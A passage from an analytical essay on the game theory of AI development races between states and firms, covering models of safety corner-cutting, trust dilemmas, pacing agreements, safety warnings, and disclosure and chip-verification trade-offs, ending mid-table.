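Which reaction matters more depends largely on $\mu$, the range of capabilities. In a closed race, only a weak winner is dangerous, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ grows. In an open race, a strong winner can also be dangerous, because one close rival is enough to make it cut corners. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising $\mu$ from 3 to 6 cuts the risk from 15% to 4% under private information, but only from 30% to 16% under public information.

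Openness is safer when capability matters little and the teams don't regard losing as a catastrophe. By these formulas, public information is safer than private information whenever enmity is below 1 and $\mu$ is no larger than the enmity, for any number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be safer in such cases, but they still conclude that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other, which is a more general claim than their formulas support.

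Armstrong and colleagues have a stronger case for saying that a race is safest with no information, when developers don't know even their own capability. But this doesn't support keeping AI projects closed, because a developer that hides its results from rivals still sees them itself. A closed race therefore corresponds to private information, where each developer knows only its own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to having no information, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know far more about what their work produces.

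More competitors also change the comparison. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ at 3, the risk is 40% with no information, 50% with private information and 54% with public information. Moving from private to public information now adds only four percentage points, because a five-team race is dangerous anyway.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. If two teams are evenly matched, the smallest cut in safety therefore decides the winner, which pushes both to abandon caution entirely. Research is seldom so predictable. For example, the German physicists' wartime mistake in measuring carbon had little to do with their ability or their precautions.

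Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs but add luck to the outcome. They model two states, and write $k$ for a state's capability minus its safety. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_i-k_j)\right)}$$

Economists call this a contest function. The number $m$, called decisiveness, measures how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. When $m$ is 0, every team has the same chance of winning. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

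Decisiveness has a large effect on evenly matched rivals who can see each other. If one lowers its safety by $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $m\varepsilon/4$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, but the extra danger reduces its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss balance at $s = 2/(me)$, up to a maximum of 1. The last column of the table uses an enmity of 0.9.

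| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 1 | Safety of equals who see each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 99.8% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Openness is dangerous when a race is close, and luck makes a close race less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low or moderate, and riskier when it is high. With an enmity of 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier option at a decisiveness of 6. For the same enmity and $\mu$, Armstrong's formulas give almost the same risk, 49%, whether information is private or public, so neither has much of a safety advantage to begin with.

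A decisiveness of 6 is quite high. If two states were equally capable and one dropped every precaution while the other kept all of its own, the first would gain a lead of 1 and, at this decisiveness, win 99.8% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that public knowledge helps because it stops weak laggards from cutting corners on safety. Their formulas only partly support this. When decisiveness is very high, the trailing state's safety is $1 - e$ times the leader's, where $e$ is enmity, however far behind it is. At an enmity of 0.9, even a hopeless laggard is only a tenth as careful as the leader. The race is safer mainly because the leader knows it is well ahead, so it can take every precaution and still almost certainly win. In another model of such races, presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is either not very capable or only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology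 until it catches up.

The loser's carelessness matters more if its own attempts can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions contribute to overall safety, as they might if both states ran dangerous tests. When enmity was high, this change raised the risk regardless of what the states knew about each other, because each got less of the benefit of its own caution. That version is probably closer to AI, since a company in second place will usually still finish its model and run it.

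### Is the AI race that decisive?

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand. They think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive between 1940 and 1942, as scientists worked out how much uranium a bomb needed.

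AI in 2026 has some features of both. Developers mostly improve on known methods, and more computing power fairly reliably produces a better model. But leads have been short, so being ahead today is weak evidence of who will be ahead in two years. Dropping a few months of testing might well decide who launches the next product first, but it probably wouldn't decide a race to superintelligence, at least while nobody knows what the remaining steps are. On this reading, the model supports openness now, but less so as those steps become clear. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

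Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same kind of contest function for two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pause. When the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does, provided that losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. That threshold assumes a decisiveness of 10, and it falls to about 0.8 at a decisiveness of 5. Somebody always wins in their model, so the added randomness affects only who wins, although Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. A state that seriously doubted anyone could succeed would have a separate reason not to race.

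### Evidence from past races and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. They cite the space race as a case where openness between close rivals increased the risk. Sputnik showed Americans that they were behind, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite, succeeding four months later. Their example of secrecy reducing risk is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race.

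Neither case tests the model closely. A failed satellite launch was embarrassing but not a disaster for both countries, and the Americans' main response was to work faster. In the model, both states always know they are racing, but South Africa's rivals didn't race partly because they didn't know how far its program had got or, in some cases, that they had anything to race against.

An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives more direct evidence about how people behave when they can see who is ahead. In pairs, 338 people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

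The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. If both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, though this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A rival's behavior had a clearer effect. After seeing the other player make an unsafe choice, people's odds of making one themselves rose by more than 80%.

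This fits the prediction that a visible deficit leads to less caution. But every group in the experiment could see the other player's position, so it can't show whether hiding positions would have been safer. Another limitation is that setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The response to a rival's recklessness is still useful evidence, because both models focus on what racers know about each other's capability rather than each other's recklessness. A developer might calm its competitors more by showing them it was running full safety tests than by publishing its capability scores.

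### When beliefs about a rival are wrong

Both models assume that teams have unbiased beliefs. Under private information, a team doesn't know its rival's capability, but it knows exactly which capabilities are possible and how likely each one is. It may misjudge a particular rival, but it won't systematically overrate its rivals. The models therefore leave out threat inflation, one of the main dangers that secrecy is supposed to create.

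Emery-Xu and colleagues' model does not allow a state to overestimate a rival for years, which matters for one of their own examples. They present the missile gap as a private-information race that secrecy made riskier, but the American forecasts were far too high for years. Elsewhere in the paper, they do note that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into capability.

An example, which comes from neither paper, shows how much an error could matter. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.5, its rival has 0.9, enmity is 1 and the highest score always wins. The leader sets its safety equal to its perceived lead divided by enmity, as it would under public information, but it overrates its rival's capability by 0.4.

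| What the leader believes about its rival | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It could be anywhere in the known range | 0.75 | 25% |
| It is at 0.9, which is true | 0.6 | 40% |
| It is at 1.3, which is false | 0.2 | 80% |

The true lead is 0.6, but the leader believes it is only 0.2, so it cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles the risk. In this race, a leader who admits that it doesn't know is safer than one who knows the truth, and both are much safer than one who is confident and wrong. The danger of secrecy therefore depends partly on what the leader assumes when it lacks information. An agency that reports a wide range of estimates may do less harm than one that reports a single alarming figure.

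The illustration assumes that the leader treats a bad estimate as certain and that luck plays no part in the outcome. When luck matters more, the same mistake does less damage. Solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations at a decisiveness of 5, with enmity still at 1, gives a leader's safety of 0.70 for a lead of 0.6 and 0.48 for a lead of 0.2. The leader is still less careful than it should be, but the drop in safety is about half as large as in the illustration.

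A bigger error could make the leader think it is behind, as many American officials did during the missile gap. At an enmity of 1 and very high decisiveness, a state that believes it is behind takes no precautions.

In these models, by contrast, a leader that underrates its rival makes the race safer but can lose it as a result. If the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that knows the truth can then overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. The risk of disaster is about 60%, compared with 80% if the leader had known how close its rival was. The lower risk would do little to reassure a government that feared its rival more than an accident.

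Some exaggerations of a rival's capability would do no harm. Armstrong's formula for safety under private information doesn't contain $\mu$, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses the same level of safety whether it thinks the strongest possible rival is at 3 or at 30. Adding very strong rivals to the range makes the team less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety. But it also makes a close contest less likely, in the same proportion, and a small cut in safety changes the result only in a close contest. The two effects cancel exactly because the model assumes that every capability is equally likely. Still, this suggests that rumors of a rival just behind are more dangerous than rumors of a rival far ahead.

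A government that assumes the worst about a rival can also count the same fear twice. The payoffs in these models already include the harm of losing. If the government then replaces its real beliefs about the rival with a pessimistic planning figure, it will take more risks than even its own fears justify.

### Racing faster and racing for longer

The models' biggest omission may be that a state can respond to a rival by speeding up. Both models fix each side's capability at the start and let it choose only how careful to be, so they can show how information affects caution, but not whether a state that sees a strong rival will hire more scientists or buy more chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that such races are too short for a state to increase its military budget much, although it can move money toward one technology. The Manhattan Project was a very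 large and rapid shift of this kind. The missile gap likewise led mostly to more missiles, and only secondarily to less careful work on them.

The competitors also choose only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival that breaks a promise. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limit of their model. They also note that it leaves out uncertainty about the capability gap and differing beliefs about how bad losing control would be. They expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, citing Armstrong and colleagues, but Armstrong's formulas can imply the opposite when rivals have moderate enmity. Other models have begun to let firms respond to each other. Hidden progress makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and a public safety warning can prompt a competitor to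 speed up, according to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026).

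## When openness supports restraint and when it sets rivals off

Suppose an AI developer could see everything inside a rival's laboratory. If it found the rival holding back, it might feel safe to do the same. If it found a breakthrough it could still match, it would probably speed up. Both responses are possible in several models of races.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which a state races only if it expects its rival to. They fear that racing could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy at home.

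The payoff table printed in their paper doesn't match this argument. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), has no table. Swapping the two numbers gives payoffs that fit the text:

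| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability $p$, holding back is worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, or $1+p$. Holding back is at least as good when

$$10p \ge 1 + p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge \tfrac{1}{9}$$

Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. That is true with these payoffs, but the payoffs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of 0 assigned to holding back alone. If holding back alone meant permanent subordination, worth −100, the rival's restraint would have to be about 93% likely to justify holding back.

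Another example in their paper also implies a high threshold. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers equally ruinous. It therefore goes ahead, because it would need to be 90% sure that China would hold back before stopping. The example leaves out the dangers of war and political upheaval. If those raised the total risk of racing to 50%, the United States would only need to be 50% sure.

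Inspections can supply some of this confidence. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 50% likely to be holding back, and inspectors would catch a secret project 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the rival is holding back rises to 83%, far more than one in nine but still short of 90%. To reach 90%, the inspectors would have to catch about 89% of secret projects.

### When each side would race anyway

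A race might instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by $c$. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins only with probability $x$.

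Before counting the shared cost, a country gains

$$G = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If $G$ is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, it is a trust dilemma, and restraint pays when the rival's restraint has a probability of at least $G/c$.

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a lone baseline country wins 25% of the time, so $G$ is 20. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates even if it is certain that the other won't, so learning the rival's plans doesn't change its choice. If the cost is 30, a country holds back when it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will too. The threshold falls to one-ninth only if the cost reaches 180.

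Seeing what the rival has done can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the countries choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. In their model, if the two paces are equally profitable until AGI arrives, the agreement holds when the cost $c$ exceeds the gain $G$ multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 20 and a cost of 10, that chance must be below 50%. The agreement breaks down when AGI seems very close, because there may be no later round in which to punish a cheat.

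According to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of disaster is high enough. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%, no matter how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

However, the amount of trust a state needs depends on how bad losing to its rival would be. If the risk of disaster is 20%, and winning is worth 1, disaster −9 and losing −1, the post's payoffs imply that a state should hold back when its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is as bad as disaster, the threshold rises to 80%. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger of superintelligence and still need very different amounts of evidence of a rival's restraint before stopping.

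### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support, and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow development without government intervention.

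In their model, two firms can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. At full speed, a firm raises its own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$.

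Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level advance together with the threshold. If one falls behind, it catches up at full speed while the leader waits. The leader may race on for a while before waiting, or may never wait if it is far enough above the threshold.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold. If the risk beyond it is constant, racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, and pacing is the only equilibrium when the risk is higher.

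Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs for the annual risk of disaster are then 10% and 20%. Racing makes both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing does, so they have no financial reason to avoid a risk below 10%. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Between 10% and 20%, each firm races if it expects the other to.

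Firms in this example would accept an 8% yearly risk of disaster, which the public presumably would not. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that they would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

### Racing behind closed doors

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, which creates an internal capability gap that the rival can't see. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race in secret for the whole lag. If safety research advances at half of full speed, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead worth six months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but the lead remains if both firms move at full speed.

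The last column below applies their formula to the same example, with profits discounted at 30% a year.

| Yearly disaster risk above the threshold | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Racing | None |
| 11% | Racing and pacing | 6 months |
| 12% | Racing and pacing | 13 months |
| 15% | Racing and pacing | 3 years |
| 25% | Pacing | No limit |

With these numbers, a delay of a few months would prevent pacing only if the risk were barely above 10%. The model therefore supports openness about unreleased systems, but in the model openness is decisive only when the risk is in the middle of the range. When the risk is low, firms race however much they can see. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the three-year limit would shrink to less than four months, so a reporting schedule that is adequate now might be too slow if AI sped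 up its own development.

Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. The firms still have to expect restraint from each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by tracking internal progress before deployment.

Roussel and colleagues describe a less cooperative response to a visible pause. In a case they call subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, but the follower fears it less and races to overtake. Catching up does no harm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium because the follower slows down once it draws level, but in subversion it keeps going. The leader therefore needs to know whether the follower will stop, and it can't tell that from the follower's current capability.

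An evolutionary model gives some further support to the idea that visible restraint can spread. Fernández Domingos and Han built it to interpret their experiment, in which people often answered an unsafe choice with one of their own. Under their reference settings, always choosing the unsafe option did best when the maximum risk to the player was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. Players can copy only if they can see each other's choices. Under the noisier settings that best fitted the experiment, no strategy dominated as clearly.

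### A safety warning that also reveals progress

A developer may have to disclose a dangerous capability so that others can protect themselves. In Ding's model, a developer finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. If it does, everyone believes the warning, and defenders can fix the problem. But advanced developers are more likely to make such discoveries, so a competitor can also infer from the warning that the developer is probably ahead.

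Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced ($q = 0.6$). The competitor gains from accelerating only if the laboratory that issued the warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced ($u = 0.5$). If the competitor accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 ($K_H$) and a less advanced one loses 1 ($K_L$), because the advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. Preparing a warning reduces a laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely. The benefit of warning, $b$, includes the value of the fix and any outside reward.

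The competitor accelerates after a warning with probability $b/b^{\dagger}$, where

$$b^{\dagger} = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u} = 2 + \frac{0.4 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.1} = 4$$

Raising the benefit from 1 to 2 therefore doubles the probability from 25% to 50%.

| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 15% | 30% |
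| Belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a warning leads to acceleration | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and then acceleration | 3% | 12% |

The belief stays at 50% because at that level the competitor is indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its plans. If the competitor never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, the belief would be 60%, and the competitor would gain by accelerating. If it always accelerated when the benefit was 2, every advanced laboratory would keep quiet, so warnings would come only from less advanced ones and the competitor would not gain by accelerating. A larger reward for warning leads more of the advanced laboratories to warn, but the competitor then accelerates more often, which deters enough of them to bring the belief back to 50%.

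The reward might not have improved safety, even though a regulator who checked only the number and accuracy of warnings would think it had worked. Using Ding's illustrative figures, suppose the fix cuts the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. Each warning lowers the risk by an average of 2 points when the benefit is 1, but by only 1 point when the benefit is 2. There are twice as many warnings at the higher benefit, so the total reduction is the same. A benefit of 1.5 would reduce the risk more than either.

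Requiring laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would be worse in this example. The competitor would know that no laboratory was withholding findings, believe that each warning was 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory, and always accelerate. Each warning would then raise the risk by 1 point. By contrast, Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the risk when the laboratory gets no outside reward and warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, because it would then have no reason to issue a warning that made the accident more likely.

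When the benefit is as small as 1, there is a second equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because the competitor would take an unexpected warning as proof of a major advance and would certainly accelerate. Ding argues that this equilibrium rests on an implausible belief, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning when no one else does.

Laboratories might also warn defenders privately. In another of Ding's examples, the chance that a public warning led to acceleration fell from 61% to 8% once laboratories had a confidential channel, and more of them reported their findings. The channel reached fewer defenders than a public warning, but the competitor could not see who used it.

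These results assume that the competitor believes the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines laboratories that suspect each other of exaggerating a danger to slow the competition. A laboratory that publishes only its most alarming results may lose its rivals' trust. Its warning is most credible to rivals who are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves, but those rivals are probably also the best placed to copy the advance.

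### After the Mythos announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program to help defenders secure important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners with access included Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, so some competitors could use the model even though Anthropic withheld it from the public.

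Soon afterward OpenAI expanded its program giving trusted security specialists access to its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Both reactions would make sense if OpenAI had taken the warning partly as an advertisement for a stronger model, but neither shows that it sped up its research. OpenAI had run the access program since February and may have expanded it to help defenders. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

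The announcement is also an imperfect test of Ding's model because Anthropic published a summary of the AI model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone. To tell whether OpenAI accelerated, an observer would need to know what it had planned before April, including its training runs and release dates.

There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress in mathematics. According to Ding, the company reported that rumors of a breakthrough by someone else were enough to make it start a targeted effort within days on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI was competing for a mathematical result, and it might respond differently if a rival's advance also revealed a serious danger.

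### When a lead discourages rivals

Research on patent races shows that disclosing progress can discourage rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite work from the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind may become discouraged. Ding describes two papers from 2026 on firms that choose whether to announce progress. Kocourek and Kováč work out when such an announcement persuades a rival to stop. Shao and colleagues study milestones that encourage a rival by showing that a project is feasible, but also discourage it by showing that the firm is further ahead than the rival thought. Firms announce these milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

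For example, suppose a patent is worth 100 and a rival must spend 20 to join or stay in the race, which is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of winning. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the invention is possible and that, if it is, each firm is equally likely to win. That gives it a 15% chance of winning, so it stays out. Then the other firm announces proof that the invention works. If the rival now has a 25% chance of winning, it joins the race, but if it has only a 10% chance, it stays out. A rival that already knew the invention was possible would have been racing with a 50% chance of winning, and would quit if the announcement showed that its chance had fallen to 10%.

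Ding's model depends on the same distinction. In it, a competitor accelerates because it thinks it can still take part of the market, but Ding notes that an insurmountable lead would discourage it. Leads between AI developers have lately been short, so most competitors that learned of a new one would probably think they could catch up.

A large lead may discourage rival AI developers less than it would discourage rivals in a patent race, because finishing second in AI is worth more. A company can sell a model that isn't the best, and a government may want one for its own defense. In the patent example, a runner-up that could earn 30 from a similar product would spend the 20 even if it were certain to lose the race.

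The effect of openness also depends on whether rivals can respond in time. In models where each side chooses its precautions only once, two equally capable rivals who can see each other are especially likely to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equally capable firms can both hold back, because each knows that the other would see it racing and start racing too. That threat deters racing only if a short head start doesn't decide the outcome. If AI developers came to believe that the next few months would settle the race, seeing that they were level could make them rush.

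## What an AI project could disclose, and what disclosure would cost

A developer can disclose one part of a project and keep the rest secret. It might let inspectors count its chips without showing them any code, or publish test scores while keeping the model's weights secret. These disclosures would calm different fears, and some would give a rival far more useful information than others would.

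### What each disclosure would show

A planner making a worst-case inference wants to know how capable a rival's best model could be. Developers mostly publish evidence of a minimum, such as a high test score, which shows that a project has at least one model that good but doesn't rule out a better one. To lower rivals' worst-case estimates, a project has to give them some reason to believe that its capabilities don't exceed a certain level.

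Announcing a project and its purpose might correct the belief that a commercial program hides a military one. The announcement would do the project little harm, because large projects are hard to hide anyway. Rivals could confirm the project's existence from satellite images and chip purchases. To check its purpose, they would have to question staff or read internal records, because a government with a second, secret program would publish the same announcement.

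Of the things a project could disclose, figures on its computing resources come closest to setting an upper limit on what it could have built. Rivals who know how many chips a project has, and how long it has run them, can estimate the largest model it could have trained, although they still have to guess how efficient its algorithms are. Inspectors can check the figures by counting the chips. But disclosure also reveals the project's budget and which buildings an enemy might want to attack.

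Test scores could correct the belief that an unreleased model is years ahead. A rival would want to run the tests itself, or have a body it trusts run them, because the developer could submit a weaker model or train a strong one to fail on purpose. But accurate scores also show a competitor how far behind it is, and sometimes that something it thought impossible can be done.

An AI project could disclose evidence of its safety practices to correct rivals' belief that it is skipping tests. That belief matters because people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to respond to others' recklessness by acting recklessly themselves. Outsiders could compare the project's test reports with what staff tell them, and repeat some of the tests. Disclosing this evidence would do little to help a rival build a better model, though a detailed description of a safeguard may help someone get around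 it.

A government could also disclose limits on use, such as a rule that its models may not launch attacks. This might correct a rival's belief that the government plans to use its AI against it, but such a promise is the hardest to check. Outsiders can't see what users ask a model to do, and the owner can drop the rule in minutes. A full check would require monitoring every running copy of the model, which would expose the military plans and trade secrets that pass through it.

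Publishing methods or weights would settle most doubts about a particular model, since rivals could run it themselves. But it would also give them the model, and they still wouldn't know the upper limit of the project's capabilities. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, for example, couldn't show whether Z.ai was withholding a stronger model.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states keep paying for arms when both sides could save money by agreeing to limits. They blame a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal information an enemy could exploit. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq's rulers had reason to fear that inspectors searching their most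 sensitive sites would also help the United States plan an attack.

A simple illustration, which is not their model, shows how the trade-off can block an agreement. Suppose inspectors see a share $t$ of each country's AI data centers. A country that cheats gains 20 if they miss the violation and loses 30 if they find it, so cheating doesn't pay when

$$20(1-t) \le 30t, \quad \text{so} \quad t \ge 0.4$$

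The agreement is worth 10 to each country, but inspections make a country easier to attack or copy. If a share $t$ of its data centers is open to inspection, the harm to the country is $20t$, so each will accept inspections of up to half its data centers. The agreement requires inspections of at least 40%, so any share between 40% and 50% works. If the harm is $40t$ instead, neither country will accept more than 25%, and they can't reach an agreement even though both would prefer limits to a race.

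Limiting the secrets an inspection reveals can help as much as improving detection. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath covers that hid their design. Inspections of AI projects would need a similar way to keep code and weights hidden.

### Telling a superintelligence project from other AI work

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the trade-off is worse when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need close access to find a violation. It is also worse when the economy and the armed forces rely heavily on the technology, because close access then reveals much more than whether there is a violation. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has no civilian use, whereas a vaccine institute can hide weapons work, as one did in the Soviet Union.

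Civilian and military uses of AI are generally hard to tell apart, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to help plan a military operation. Inspections could also expose unrelated private information, since an inspector with full access to a cloud company's data center might see the records of banks and hospitals.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI work, which would let rivals tell the two apart. They are right about most civilian AI, since a shopping assistant doesn't need 100,000 chips. But the companies closest to superintelligence pay for their research partly by selling the models they build along the way. From outside, a training run for next year's product looks the same as one meant to produce something far beyond it. The two will probably become harder to separate as AI does more of the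 research, because the same chips can run models that design experiments and models that serve customers.

A project would stand out if it stopped selling to the public and used nearly all its computing power internally, so a careful cheater would keep selling to avoid notice.

If governments agreed to prohibit every training run above a certain size, inspectors wouldn't need to know what a run was for. But the rule would also block useful civilian models of that size, and better algorithms would steadily reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore much stronger if governments are willing to restrict all of the largest runs than if they want to restrict only those aimed at superintelligence.

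### Checking chips, models and people

Most verification proposals start with the chips. Countries would declare their data centers and register the chips inside. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access.

The original declaration is the weak point. ChinaTalk's middle estimate of China's computing power is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and its upper estimate is 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million, outsiders relying on these estimates couldn't rule out that it had another two million, enough to fill about 25 campuses the size of Horinger.

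Hardware could help inspectors track chips after the first count. A chip, or a small processor added beside it, would answer signals from servers in known places and prove its identity with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. That is enough to show that a chip has not left the country, but too imprecise to help anyone bomb it. A thief who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

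Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. One proposal is for each data center to keep a register of its work, which inspectors would check until the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 35% of the chips' top speed, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 40 million of them, or 4.5% of the total, so inspectors who had verified 95% of the year's work still couldn't rule one out.

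One way to check the register would be to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet. Another would be to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, without showing inspectors the contents.

A cruder method is to seal chips into small groups and limit how much data can pass in and out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. If such a group produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 4 bytes each, it needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. Several groups training a trillion-weight model together would have to exchange updates of about 2 terabytes, and at that rate a single update would take 58 days. Compression could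 shorten that time considerably, so the limit would need a wide margin.

Governments may also want to test each other's models without either side handing its models over. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that neither side can look into, and both sides could approve the test before it ran. Each government would still need to show that the tested model was the one it was using.

People can reveal things that no device would detect, including what a project is for. But whistleblowing depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 1,000 people know, someone will almost certainly report it that year, but if only 30 know, the chance is 14%.

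| Check | Readiness | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
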